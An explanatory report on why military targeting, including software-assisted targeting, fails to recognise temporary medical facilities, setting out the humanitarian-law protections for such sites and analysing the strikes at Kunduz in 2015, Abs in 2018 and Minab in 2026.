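# Why automated military targeting struggles to recognise temporary medical facilities

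## What a temporary medical facility is and how strikes are decided

A temporary medical facility is a place set up for a limited time to treat the wounded and sick, such as a field hospital, a tented clinic or an aid station. An army surgical team may work in tents for two months, while an aid station near the front may occupy a cellar for three days. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), forbid attacks on these places just as they do on permanent hospitals. Armed forces increasingly use software to sort the images, signals and database records from which they choose targets. This software has to handle medical sites that did not exist last month and may be gone before anyone updates a map.

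A field hospital might consist of a dozen tents, with generators and a vehicle park, two hundred metres from an army base. An enemy may bomb the base, which is a military objective because it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. To spare the hospital, the enemy would have to use its sensors, software, databases and staff to establish that the tents hold patients, where the hospital ends and the base begins, and whether both facts still hold on the day of the attack. An overhead image shows little of this, because both sites have tents, trucks, generators and people in uniform. Some building materials also suit both uses. *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025), by Rao and Breitegger, two legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a recurring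 scenario in which checkpoint officials suspect that the pillars for a field clinic could go into a fortified position instead.

### What the law protects

The fullest definition of a medical unit is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 8(e) defines medical units as military or civilian establishments set up to find, collect, move, diagnose or treat the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, or to prevent disease (United Nations, 1979). First aid counts as treatment, and units may be "fixed or mobile, permanent or temporary". Under Article 8(k), a temporary unit must serve only medical purposes for the whole of its limited period. A school hall that takes in casualties for a week therefore qualifies for that week, provided no troops are also housed there. A map of buildings does not show when this protection starts and ends.

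Under Article 12(2), civilian units must also either belong to a party to the conflict, be recognised and authorised by a party's competent authority, or come from a neutral state, an aid society of such a state or an impartial international humanitarian organisation. A tent clinic that volunteers open without authorisation falls outside that article. The tent is still a civilian object, which the Protocol also forbids attacking, but it lacks the extra rules that lawyers call specific protection.

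Medical facilities are protected because of their medical function. The distinctive emblem, a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white ground, only signals that protection. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes this point and describes a case where displaying the emblem did harm. After Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medical staff stop displaying it. Article 18 of the Protocol does require the parties to try to make their medical units identifiable and, with the consent of the competent authority, to mark them (an annex contains the technical rules). But an attacker who concludes that a site is not a hospital because it has no emblem still misunderstands the law, as well as misreading the image.

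Notification means telling a warring party where a medical site is so that it does not attack it. Article 12(3) of Additional Protocol I invites the parties to notify each other of the location of their *fixed* medical units, but they must respect these units even if they have not been notified. The word "fixed" is in the Treaty Series text but missing from a booklet edition, the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. A 1972 draft among the papers of the United Nations also included the word, but was otherwise stricter. It said the parties were to make the locations known "as far as possible", whereas the final text only invites them to do so.

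The invitation in Article 12(3) to report locations therefore does not cover an aid station that moves every few days. A tented field hospital is harder to classify. The Protocol distinguishes fixed units from mobile ones and, separately, permanent units from temporary ones, but it defines only "permanent" and "temporary", so a hospital that stands in one field for two months is arguably both fixed and temporary. Armies and charities can still report the locations of mobile units, and many would want to, but Article 12(3) does not request these locations, which an attacker is least likely to have already.

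#### Standing too close to a military objective

Article 12(4) bans any use of medical units to shield military objectives from attack. Under a weaker second rule, the parties must, "whenever possible", place medical units where attacks on military objectives will not endanger them. The field hospital beside the base may or may not break this second rule, since surgeons who treat soldiers have good reason to work near them.

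On the ICRC lawyers' account, a hospital near a military base keeps its protection unless someone put it there on purpose as a shield. An earlier article, *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025), includes placement "with the intention of shielding" among the acts that can forfeit protection. A satellite image cannot show that intention. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, an attacker also keeps its duties towards civilians when the other side has broken the rules on shielding. Closeness to a base therefore puts the hospital in more danger and makes it harder to recognise, but does not by itself change its legal status.

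#### Losing protection, and the warning that must come first

Health facilities have no absolute immunity, as Chatham House notes. A facility loses its specific protection only if three conditions are all met. Someone must use it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy; the attacker must give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate; and the warning must go unheeded. Rao and Breitegger give examples of harmful acts from state practice, such as setting up a firing position in a medical post or using a facility as an ammunition dump, a military observation post or a shelter for healthy combatants. Even then, the attacker must establish that the facility meets the definition of a military objective, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and take precautions to reduce it.

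Article 13(2) lists what does not count as a harmful act. Medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries or an escort may guard the unit. The unit may hold rifles taken from the wounded until someone hands them over, and soldiers may be inside as patients. Much of this is visible to a drone camera, and an analyst who does not already know that the tents are a hospital could easily mistake them for a garrison.

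For other civilian objects, an attacker may skip the warning when circumstances do not permit one. Rao and Breitegger argue that military necessity never excuses skipping it for medical facilities, and that one of its purposes is to let the attacker check the allegation of misuse and correct an error. In *Attacks on the medical mission*, Maon (2026), legal director of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), wants the warning to give precise details of the alleged misuse and to go to the medical authorities in charge of the hospital as well as to the opposing party. She objects that warring parties now decide by themselves, using secret intelligence, whether a facility has lost its protection.

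The warning rule is limited because an attacker warns only places it believes to be medical. If analysts have classified a hospital's tents as barracks, no warning goes out, and nobody at the hospital gets the chance to protest, which could have exposed the mistake.

#### Doubt

Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol (ICRC edition), an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The article gives a place of worship, a dwelling and a school as examples, and introduces them with "such as", which leaves room for a civilian clinic. The presumption is hard to apply to a tent until someone knows what the tent is for, because its shape doesn't show its normal purpose. The presumption doesn't cover an army's own field hospital, which is not a civilian object.

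Article 57 partly fills this gap. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection, which covers military field hospitals. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

#### States outside the Protocol

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but have not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined it either. All six are still bound by the Geneva Conventions, which every state has accepted, and by customary law, the rules that states follow in the belief that they are legally bound to.

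The gap is smaller for medical sites than it sounds. Rao and Breitegger cite Articles 19, 21 and 22 of the First Geneva Convention, on the medical units of armed forces, and Articles 18 and 19 of the Fourth, on civilian hospitals. They also cite Rule 28 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which the ICRC applies to wars both between and within states. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law cites the same Conventions and both Additional Protocols for the protection of fixed, mobile, permanent and temporary units. The Conventions also require a warning before protection ends.

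Some of the Protocol's details do not apply to a non-party, including the invitation to notify and the exact wording on doubt. The United States has moved closer to the Protocol's position on doubt. For years the Department of Defense denied that the law contained a presumption of civilian status, but in July 2023 it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

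### From finding a target to attacking it

Targeting is a chain of decisions by many people. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) list its stages as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, usually in a cycle. How long each stage lasts depends mostly on whether the target was known before the operation began.

In planned targeting, which US doctrine calls deliberate targeting, staff officers start with what the commander wants to achieve and look for places whose loss would bring it about. Intelligence analysts build a file on each candidate, recording where it is, what happens there and what the enemy would lose. Other analysts vet the intelligence, and lawyers and planners check whether attacking the target would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the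 harm to anything nearby. A commander approves the attack, a crew carries it out, and afterwards someone assesses the damage. The process can take days or months.

Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that someone finds, or that change, during an operation. US forces describe it with a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, a drone crew might notice vehicles gathering at a group of tents, fix the position, keep the camera on it, ask for permission and a weapon, and fire. The same legal questions apply, but the people answering them may have only minutes, and they rely mainly on what the sensor shows and what they can look up quickly.

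A temporary hospital is at risk in both planned and dynamic targeting. Planned targeting leaves time to make inquiries, but the target file may predate the hospital. Someone who approves a strike on a base using a six-week-old file will not see a hospital that was set up four weeks ago. In dynamic targeting, the imagery is current and shows the tents, but there may be no time to find out whose they are.

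#### The no-strike list

A no-strike list is a military database of sites that may not be attacked without special review. It includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. Intelligence staff compile it from maps, their own reporting, and information from governments, United Nations bodies and aid organisations. Each entry gives a rough description of the site and its location.

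Staff use the list to check whether the proposed aim point is on it and which listed sites are close enough for blast or fragments to reach. The second check is how a hospital two hundred metres from a base should be identified in the plan for striking the base. In planned targeting both checks are routine, and the list can influence the plan early, while staff are still building the target file. In dynamic targeting staff have to check on the spot, using whatever version of the list the unit holds.

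A site's absence from the list has no legal weight. It means only that nobody has added the site, and the duty to verify the target still applies. But an officer who has four minutes to decide and finds no entry for a site may well feel that the target has been verified.

#### Where the software comes in

A classifier is a trained program that assigns an image or a signal to one of a set of categories. It is used early, at the finding and identifying stages, when there is more imagery than people can look at. It can only assign the categories it was given, and this limits every later stage. If the categories are "tent", "truck" and "building", the program may label every tent in a field hospital correctly without indicating that there are patients inside. It may label the whole hospital a military camp if "military camp" is a category and there are no medical ones.

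A decision-support system is software that analyses data and may propose targets, while a person decides on the attack. It need not involve machine learning. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that armed forces have used computerised tools of this kind for decades, many of them running on fixed rules, and that such a system can help at any stage of targeting. The newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI*, separate two jobs that people often run together:

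- *Processing intelligence.* MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radar and other sensors, uses image recognition to detect vehicles, structures and changes in terrain, and, according to the company, sends an alert when conditions that the user has set are met. A user who asked for alerts about new tents and trucks near a base would get one for the field hospital.
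- *Nominating targets.* Gospel, an Israeli system, locates and evaluates buildings and other structures as possible targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Israel says that a human operator must always approve the attack.

As Wood and colleagues observe, the same error can arise in either kind of system. It matters more in a nomination, because someone who reads "tents, new, 200 m from base" still has to work out what the tents are, while "proposed target" already gives them an answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that answer harder to overturn. Little is known about how often this happens in real strikes. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what role such software played in any particular attack without privileged access. Reports that an army *owns* a targeting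 system are not evidence that the system chose a given target.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human input once someone has activated it. People therefore have to make any judgement about the hospital before activation, when they choose the area, time and type of target. Wood and colleagues describe weapons with only "last mile" autonomy, including drones that carry on to a target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. They also cite a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, which can reportedly capture fixed targets without operator intervention after training on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at ordinary video speeds, and they question whether it is enough. Planners could load a no-strike list into an autonomous weapon as a set of forbidden areas, which would protect the hospital if it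 were on the list. Otherwise the hospital's protection would depend on the classifier inside the weapon, and no person would check the classifier's decision.

### Three kinds of failure

Mistaken strikes on temporary medical facilities can result from errors at different points in the targeting process, and the remedies for these errors have little in common.

The site may be visible but not recognised as medical. The tents appear in the image, perhaps for hours, but the classifier has no medical category, or the analyst takes the sentries and trucks as signs of a garrison. Better sensors, training images and markings could reduce this kind of recognition failure.

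A *record failure* is a fault in the stored information. Someone may have left the field hospital off the no-strike list or entered the wrong coordinates, or the hospital may have moved without the list being updated. An entry can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, it may give a single point at the hospital's front gate without showing that the surgical tents stretch a hundred metres towards the base. Improving the classifier would not correct any of these entries, although a good classifier might help someone notice a discrepancy between its output and the list.

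In a *delivery failure*, the correct information exists but does not reach the people who decide. For example, a charity sends its coordinates to a headquarters, which files them without passing them to the crew that later finds the tents. Or the crew has doubts but cannot reach anyone who could settle them. More data does not help here, but working communication channels do. Maon reports that MSF has been able to keep hospitals running in war zones when it set up simple procedures with the warring parties, including hotlines.

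A single strike can combine all three, and it often takes an investigation to tell them apart. An outside observer can't tell whether a hospital was never on the list or was listed but the entry never reached the aircrew.

Some attacks on hospitals are deliberate. Maon writes that in various real situations attackers choose to deprive the enemy and its population of health care as a strategy, and cover this by claiming that the hospital had forfeited its protection. No classifier or database would prevent such an attack, because the attacker knows the target is a hospital. An accurate list of medical sites might even help the attacker find one. Outsiders can struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an error, because the armed force that holds the evidence usually keeps it secret.

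## Kunduz 2015 and Abs 2018, two medical sites struck after their locations were shared

The US attack on MSF's trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 is a rare case in which outsiders can read the attacker's records. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) contains the crew's conversations aboard the aircraft and traces the emails that carried the hospital's coordinates. MSF (2015) published a review from inside the hospital, with a log of the calls its staff made. The US report is heavily redacted, and the generals who led the inquiry served in the armed forces they were investigating. Still, the two documents agree on most of what happened to the coordinates.

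The Kunduz hospital had been open since August 2011, employed 460 people and had 92 beds, which staff increased to 140 in the week of the attack. A temporary facility such as a tented clinic would have been much harder for an attacker to know about. Nobody has shown that AI caused this strike or the later one at Abs, in Yemen.

### Where the coordinates went

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September. The next day MSF emailed the hospital's GPS coordinates to the US Department of Defense, the US army in Kabul and the Afghan ministries of defence and the interior. The email gave one point for the main hospital building and another for an office in the same compound. Both American recipients confirmed that they had received the message and passed it on. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan counted at least 35 people who received the location by email before the strike.

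The hospital had also been on the US no-strike list since 28 October 2014, so the list was correct for this building. But staff did not add the three other sites that MSF reported on 29 September 2015 until 23 October, 24 days after the message and 20 days after the strike. A temporary facility would be in much the same position as these three sites, because an attacker may first learn of it from a message sent during the fighting.

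The hospital was on the no-strike list, but nobody consulted the list for either of the two plans US officers wrote for retaking parts of the city. Lawyers reviewed both plans, and the procedure did not require anyone to check the list. Headquarters changed the procedure that same month so that plans had to take the list into account. The change would not necessarily have saved the hospital, since no specific plan covered the night of the strike.

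The aircraft was an AC-130U, a gunship that circles its target while firing. It took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft supporting US troops in the city had run out of ammunition. Its crew left without a briefing or any charts of protected sites, and its guidance systems lacked no-strike data for Kunduz. At 18:47 an officer emailed a file showing the hospital's location to the crew's electronic warfare officer. The email had not reached his computer when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters checked that he had received it, and nobody read him the coordinates by radio, although the crew's radio still worked and they made five voice reports that night.

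In Kunduz, the hospital's location did not reach the people who needed it. CENTCOM, the US command that keeps the no-strike list for the region, acknowledges in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that MSF supplied the correct coordinates and that staff entered them properly in a database, but says the crew had no ready access to it. The commander on the ground did not know about the hospital either, although troops under him had received its location.

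### How the crew came to watch the wrong compound

The intended target was a compound of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service, about 400 metres from the hospital. Afghan special forces, who believed that the Taliban held the compound, planned to raid it that night. The US ground commander was in the police headquarters and could not see either site. His Afghan partners had given him the target's coordinates and description, partly through an interpreter. He spoke to the aircraft's crew through a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who directs air strikes from the ground. Neither man told the crew that he could not see the target.

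The coordinates were right, but the crew had moved the aircraft away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and its sensors were less accurate at that distance. When the operator pointed his camera at the coordinates, it settled on an open field 329 metres west of the NDS compound. He searched the area and found a large compound, the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. The fire control officer then changed the target location in the aircraft's fire control system to that compound.

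The navigator told the controller about the 300-metre discrepancy and asked whether the large compound was the objective. About 15 seconds later, the controller said it was. The crew never read out the coordinates of the compound on their screen, which could have shown that the two sides were talking about different places.

The crew could see nine people and had not seen anyone carrying a weapon. When the navigator reported nine adult males, the controller replied in less than a minute that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile.

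The crew came closest to catching the mistake when the aircraft moved back over the city. The sensor operator pointed his camera at the original coordinates again, and this time it showed the NDS compound. He told his colleagues that the building looked like a county prison and asked them to be certain they had the right compound before declaring anyone hostile. The navigator acknowledged him but gave the controller only the outdated report that the coordinates had led to an open field. He then asked for a description of the target.

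The controller described an outer wall with several buildings inside and an arch-shaped main gate. When the crew asked which side the gate was on, he said north. The investigators remarked that the description fitted a typical Afghan urban area. The gate was the only detail that could distinguish the two compounds, and it matched the hospital instead of the intended target, the NDS compound. The hospital had a covered vehicle gate on its north side, while the NDS compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. The crew discussed whether a covered overhang counted as an arch and decided it did. One participant later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the objective.

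Before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the centre of the compound. The controller, who had never seen the building, said yes. The investigators criticised the navigator's "leading communication". Asking what shape the main building was would at least have tested whether they meant the same place.

The attack would have been unlawful even if it had hit the right compound. The ground commander said he believed enemy fire had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the NDS compound. The convoy was about 9 kilometres away and not under fire, and the gunship's crew had been watching it. The investigators called the commander's account implausible. They found that nobody at the hospital had shown hostile intent and the strike violated the rules of engagement.

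### The calls during the attack

The crew watched the hospital and the people around it for 68 minutes, then opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds. Until 02:07, nobody outside the aircraft knew the coordinates of the building it was watching. The crew then radioed them to a headquarters, where staff neither acknowledged nor plotted them.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:08 | First rounds hit the hospital |
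| 02:19 | MSF in Kabul phones a US special operations headquarters to report the attack |
| 02:32 | MSF in New York phones the US Department of Defense, and MSF in Kabul phones a UN liaison officer |
| 02:33 | An officer at the special operations headquarters tells its operations centre that the aircraft is hitting the trauma centre |
| 02:38 | The controller on the ground tells the crew to cease fire |
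| 02:52 | MSF receives a text from the military saying the sender still does not know what happened |
| 03:13 | MSF in Kabul texts the UN liaison officer that the attack has stopped |

After the 02:19 call, the operations centre asked the crew for the coordinates of its target, which it supplied. The headquarters' digital map showed the hospital at that spot, but the staff assumed that the hospital was somewhere near the target. They asked the crew whether any fire was affecting a major compound to the south, and the crew replied that all of it was landing in and around the T-shaped building. Nobody matched the target to the hospital until an officer had phoned MSF back to confirm the hospital's position. Nobody ordered a pause in the meantime, so the hospital remained under fire for 19 minutes after MSF's first call.

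U.S. Forces-Afghanistan said the attack lasted 30 minutes and 8 seconds. MSF estimated about an hour, with some witnesses saying an hour and a quarter, and its log records a call at 03:10 about continuing strikes. People in a burning building can hardly time the last round, so the aircraft's recording is probably the better evidence for when the gun fired, although it comes from the force that carried out the attack.

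The US investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF (2016) later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

### Was it a mistake?

MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but that MSF did not know why it had happened or what the aircrew had seen. MSF's review found that the fire repeatedly and precisely hit the main building, which matched the coordinates MSF had sent, and left the rest of the compound comparatively untouched.

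That is good evidence that the crew aimed at this building, which is also the US account. It doesn't show that the crew knew it was a hospital, and their recorded conversations suggest they did not. US intelligence knew that Taliban fighters were being treated there, but a hospital doesn't lose its protection by treating wounded fighters. The investigators found no specific report confirming that insurgents used the hospital as a base or a weapons store, and they say the aircrew knew nothing of this intelligence.

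According to CENTCOM, the US commander in Afghanistan found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. He did not call this a war crime, a label CENTCOM says is typically reserved for intentional acts. The inquiry identified 16 service members for possible discipline, and their superiors chose administrative penalties.

The hospital's markings did not prevent the attack. The day before, MSF staff had put two of the charity's flags on the roof, in addition to one already at the entrance. The hospital was also one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light. The investigators thought a red cross, red crescent or red "H" might have stopped the attack, but this is a guess, since the crew were looking through night sensors and an infrared camera may not show coloured markings. At least one of the crew had watched the site on an earlier mission without realising it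 was a medical facility.

### Abs

In June 2018, a Saudi-led coalition aircraft hit a temporary medical facility, the cholera treatment centre that MSF had just built at Abs in north-western Yemen.

According to MSF, markings on the roof identified the building as medical, and the charity had repeatedly given the coalition the building's location. The coalition's own assessment team also reviewed the strike.

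MSF can prove what it sent and what was on its roof, but not that anyone entered the coordinates in a no-strike list or that the aircrew ever had them. The assessment team is better placed to establish what the planners and pilots knew, because it can question them. But a pilot's failure to see a marking does not prove that the roof had none, nor does a missing list entry prove that MSF sent no message. At Kunduz, MSF had proof of receipt, yet the crew did not know that the building was a hospital. Only the coalition's internal messages could show whether the same happened at Abs. If it did, the fault would lie between the coalition's liaison office and its aircraft.

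### What 2,000 incidents add

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to think that the combination of a broken data link, tired soldiers and a badly worded question at Kunduz was not a freak event. The paper reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. It draws on earlier work on civilian harm by one of its co-authors, Larry Lewis, a researcher at the US research organisation CNA.

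In some of these incidents, commanders had deliberately accepted harm to civilians for a military gain, but the vast majority came from human error. The people deciding on the attack either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. In many of the mistaken identifications, someone had linked intelligence to the wrong place or person, or had read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour. Both errors happened at Kunduz, where the crew took a report about the NDS compound to be about the hospital, and the controller declared nine people hostile without seeing them.

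For attacks on hospitals, Devitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error:

- *Failures of deconfliction.* Deconfliction means keeping attacks away from sites whose locations the attacker has been told. It fails when a hospital has reported its position, and may even be on the no-strike list, but the attack goes ahead. This category takes in both record failures and delivery failures.
- *Failures of identification.* These are recognition failures, including failures to see the emblem.

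Two kinds of error have been identified in both the Kunduz strike and the coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen, namely failures to recognise a hospital and failures in the list of protected sites. Recognition and the list are separate safeguards, and both failed in these cases. Either could have prevented a strike, since a crew can hold fire if it recognises a hospital or if an accurate list tells it the site is protected.

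Devitt and colleagues report that most of the hospital attacks in Yemen came from dynamic targeting, as the Kunduz attack did, with little time to consult the no-strike list. At Kunduz, US forces had directed 22 air strikes in and around the city in the four days before the attack. By the last night they were working from coordinates and descriptions passed over the radio. Devitt and colleagues also note that medical sites may be in tents or in buildings put up for another purpose, where a crew has even less information to identify them.

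This evidence calls for caution. The paper gives no breakdown of the 2,000 incidents and no count of the hospital attacks. It also says that the hospitals it discusses, including the one at Kunduz, displayed a red crescent, whereas the US investigation found only MSF flags there. Its conclusion about human error concerns armed forces that are trying to obey the law, and the paper cites evidence that Russia and Syria attacked protected medical facilities intentionally. It also proposes a technical system to prevent such mistakes, which gives its authors some interest in finding that mistakes are the main problem.

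### What software could have caught

The most useful program at Kunduz would have been a simple distance check, with no machine learning or image recognition. When the fire control officer entered the position of the large compound, a computer could have measured its distance to every site on the no-strike list and raised an alarm if any was close. The hospital had been on the list for almost a year, and the alarm would have come about an hour before the first round. The aircraft would have needed a copy of the list on board before take-off, because a system that fetched the list over the data link would have failed when the link did.

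Software could also have compared the crew's aim point with the coordinates from the ground and reported that they were hundreds of metres apart, but it is less clear that this would have helped. The crew already knew about the gap and had explained it away, first by supposing that the coordinates were off and then by relying on the description. They could easily have dismissed a warning about a problem they thought they had resolved, whereas a warning that the building was a hospital would have given them new information.

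A third check would have been to send the aim point automatically to headquarters, where the map showed the hospital. Because the data link was down, the crew would have had to radio the position, as they eventually did. If someone at headquarters had typed in the coordinates, a program could have compared them with the map in the minute before the crew fired. The same program could have saved time after MSF's first call, when the staff had the target's position but thought it was a different place. The convoy's position was also available as tracking data, so software could have shown that the commander was wrong to believe the convoy was under fire near the target.

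If the crew had asked an image recognition program to find the compound that best fitted the controller's description, with a perimeter wall, several buildings and a gate on the north side, it would very likely have picked the hospital, as the crew did, because the hospital fitted the description better than the real target. A classifier that counted nine adult men would also have been correct, but the count would not have shown that they were at a hospital. The word "hostile" came from forces on the ground, and software that accepted it as an input would have passed the error on, perhaps with a confidence score attached.

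Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, use Kunduz as an example in a paper on how AI might support military command. They attribute the strike to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target. The US military did have accurate intelligence on the hospital's location, but did not get it to the crew. The paper also warns that AI systems may reduce people to supervising outputs they do not understand well enough to challenge. At Kunduz the sensor operator did challenge the identification, but his doubts reached only the navigator. Software that presented the hospital as a confirmed match would have made it harder for him to speak up.

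The distance check would not have sounded an alarm for a crew aiming at any of the three other sites that MSF reported on 29 September, because those sites were not yet on the list when the gunship took off.

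## Minab 2026, a school and a clinic beside a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, guided missiles hit a compound in the southern Iranian town of Minab used by a coastal missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school next door, killing more than 150 people there, and the Shahid Absalan clinic, which stood behind its own walls inside the compound. Neither was a temporary facility. The school had been separate from the base for more than nine years, and the clinic had reportedly been open for thirteen months.

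At Kunduz the US no-strike list was correct, but the aircrew never saw it. At Minab the main US database still wrongly described the school as part of the base. This error occurred in planned targeting, against buildings that had stood in the same place for years. The record for a field hospital's site can become outdated in the same way within days.

### How the site changed

The US classification was probably correct once. Shiva Amelirad, who represents an Iranian teachers' organisation abroad, said the school building used to be the compound's command headquarters. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* includes her account and an analysis of satellite images from 2013 onwards. The campaign group Human Rights Watch similarly analysed about 40 publicly available images from the past 25 years.

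| Date | What the images show | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2013 | The school building is inside the base's outer wall, which has guard posts and a controlled entrance | Amnesty International |
| February to September 2016 | A new inner wall separates the building from the base, and a street entrance without a security post appears | Human Rights Watch |
| 2016 | Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building disappear | Human Rights Watch |
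| August 2017 | The courtyard has the lines of a football pitch | Human Rights Watch |
| 2017 and 2018 | Painted walls and grounds look like those of other schools in the area | Amnesty International |
| 2022 to 2024 | More inner walls divide up the rest of the compound | Human Rights Watch |
| 1 December 2025 | People are standing in front of the school, which seems to have new paint | Amnesty International |
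| 28 February 2026, 10:23 | The school and the compound are intact | Human Rights Watch |

The wall and the gate showed only that someone had separated the building from the base. From about August 2017, an analyst with a good commercial image could have recognised it as a school by its pitch and paint. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to the legal analysis in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

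The area around the school was still military. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put living quarters for the missile unit about 165 yards (150 metres) from the school. Some pupils were children of Guard officers. A journalist interviewed in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* accused Iran of using civilians as shields, and Amnesty International also faults Iran for keeping a school beside a base. But Human Rights Watch found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes, and neither its location nor the parents' jobs made it a military objective.

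### What the US databases contained

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that at least one US analyst had detected modifications to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database that informs targeting. A September Bloomberg report, also published by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), drew on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. By this account, US intelligence had held the correct information for more than six years, but the main database still classified the building as a Guard facility.

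Just Security traces that label to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to CENTCOM, the command that ran the strikes. CENTCOM officers reportedly turned the data into coordinates without checking it against current images.

CNN reported in July that the targeting systems had flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. If it is right, linking the analyst's note to the main database might not have been enough to prevent the strike, because commanders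 were already overriding warnings about old data.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But seven years before the strike, in early 2019, the inner wall was more than two years old and the courtyard already had its pitch. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show a playground, or perhaps nobody looked at them closely.

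### The clinic inside the compound

The clinic has had much less attention than the school, although it is more like a field hospital because it is a military medical facility inside an enemy base. A sign at one of the compound's road entrances named the clinic and the health command of the Guard's navy. Major General Hossein Salami, then the Guard's commander-in-chief, opened the clinic in January 2025, according to Iranian state media cited by Human Rights Watch. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* dates the walls around it to between 2022 and 2024.

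Human Rights Watch found a clear impact on the clinic's roof in a satellite image from 2 March. A sharper image from 4 March showed damage to five buildings, including the school and the clinic, consistent with a large munition entering through the roof of each and then exploding. At least eight places in the area had taken direct hits, and the small round entry holes suggested highly accurate guided weapons. The attackers therefore probably aimed at the clinic itself, rather than hitting it with a missile meant for the building next door. As at Kunduz, the accuracy of the strikes indicates where the attackers aimed, but not what they thought the building was.

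Little is known about casualties at the clinic. Minab's prosecutor listed a pharmacy technician from the clinic among the dead, and Airwars (2026), a British group that counts civilian casualties, names him as Edris Gharibzadeh. The prosecutor's list does not include where he died. Human Rights Watch could not immediately obtain information about people who may have been killed elsewhere in the compound.

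The clinic's legal position differs slightly from the school's because, as part of the Guard's navy, it was a military medical establishment. The First Geneva Convention protects such establishments unless someone misuses them and ignores a warning. On the public evidence the clinic was very probably protected, although Human Rights Watch could not establish how the Guard was using each part of the compound at the time. The presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt covered only the school, but the duty to verify the target applied to both.

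The clinic was also harder to recognise from above than the school. Satellite images could show that it had its own walls, but by then walls and gates divided much of the compound, and the clinic, unlike the school, had no playground. The best clue was its sign, which faced the road. Someone uploaded a photograph of the sign to Google Maps in February 2026, the month of the strike, so a planner who looked the place up might have found the photograph.

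### From years to days

Neither the 2019 note nor any image from that year could have protected the clinic, which opened almost six years later. Someone had to look at the compound again between January 2025 and February 2026, work out that one walled section was now medical, and enter this in the database the planners used. It is not publicly known whether anyone did, or how the US records classified the clinic.

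Analysts and planners have to do the same work much faster for a field hospital. If one opens four weeks before a strike, analysts have only that long to notice it, identify it and correct the record, and planners must read the correction before they approve the target. At Minab, an analyst noticed the school within about three years of the wall going up, but the correction still had not reached the main database when the missiles hit. Even a much better system could easily deliver a correction for a two-month hospital after the patients had left.

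The risk is greatest when an army sets up a hospital inside a base or in a former barracks, because the site may already have a target record that was accurate until the hospital moved in. A new tented camp in an empty field has no old military label that could mislead a planner. A converted building may become a barracks again when the hospital closes, so its record has to allow for changes in both directions.

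### Maven and the first day's targets

CENTCOM built its target list with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff plan and coordinate operations. The Pentagon made Maven a formal, long-term programme in March 2026. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the Pentagon, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

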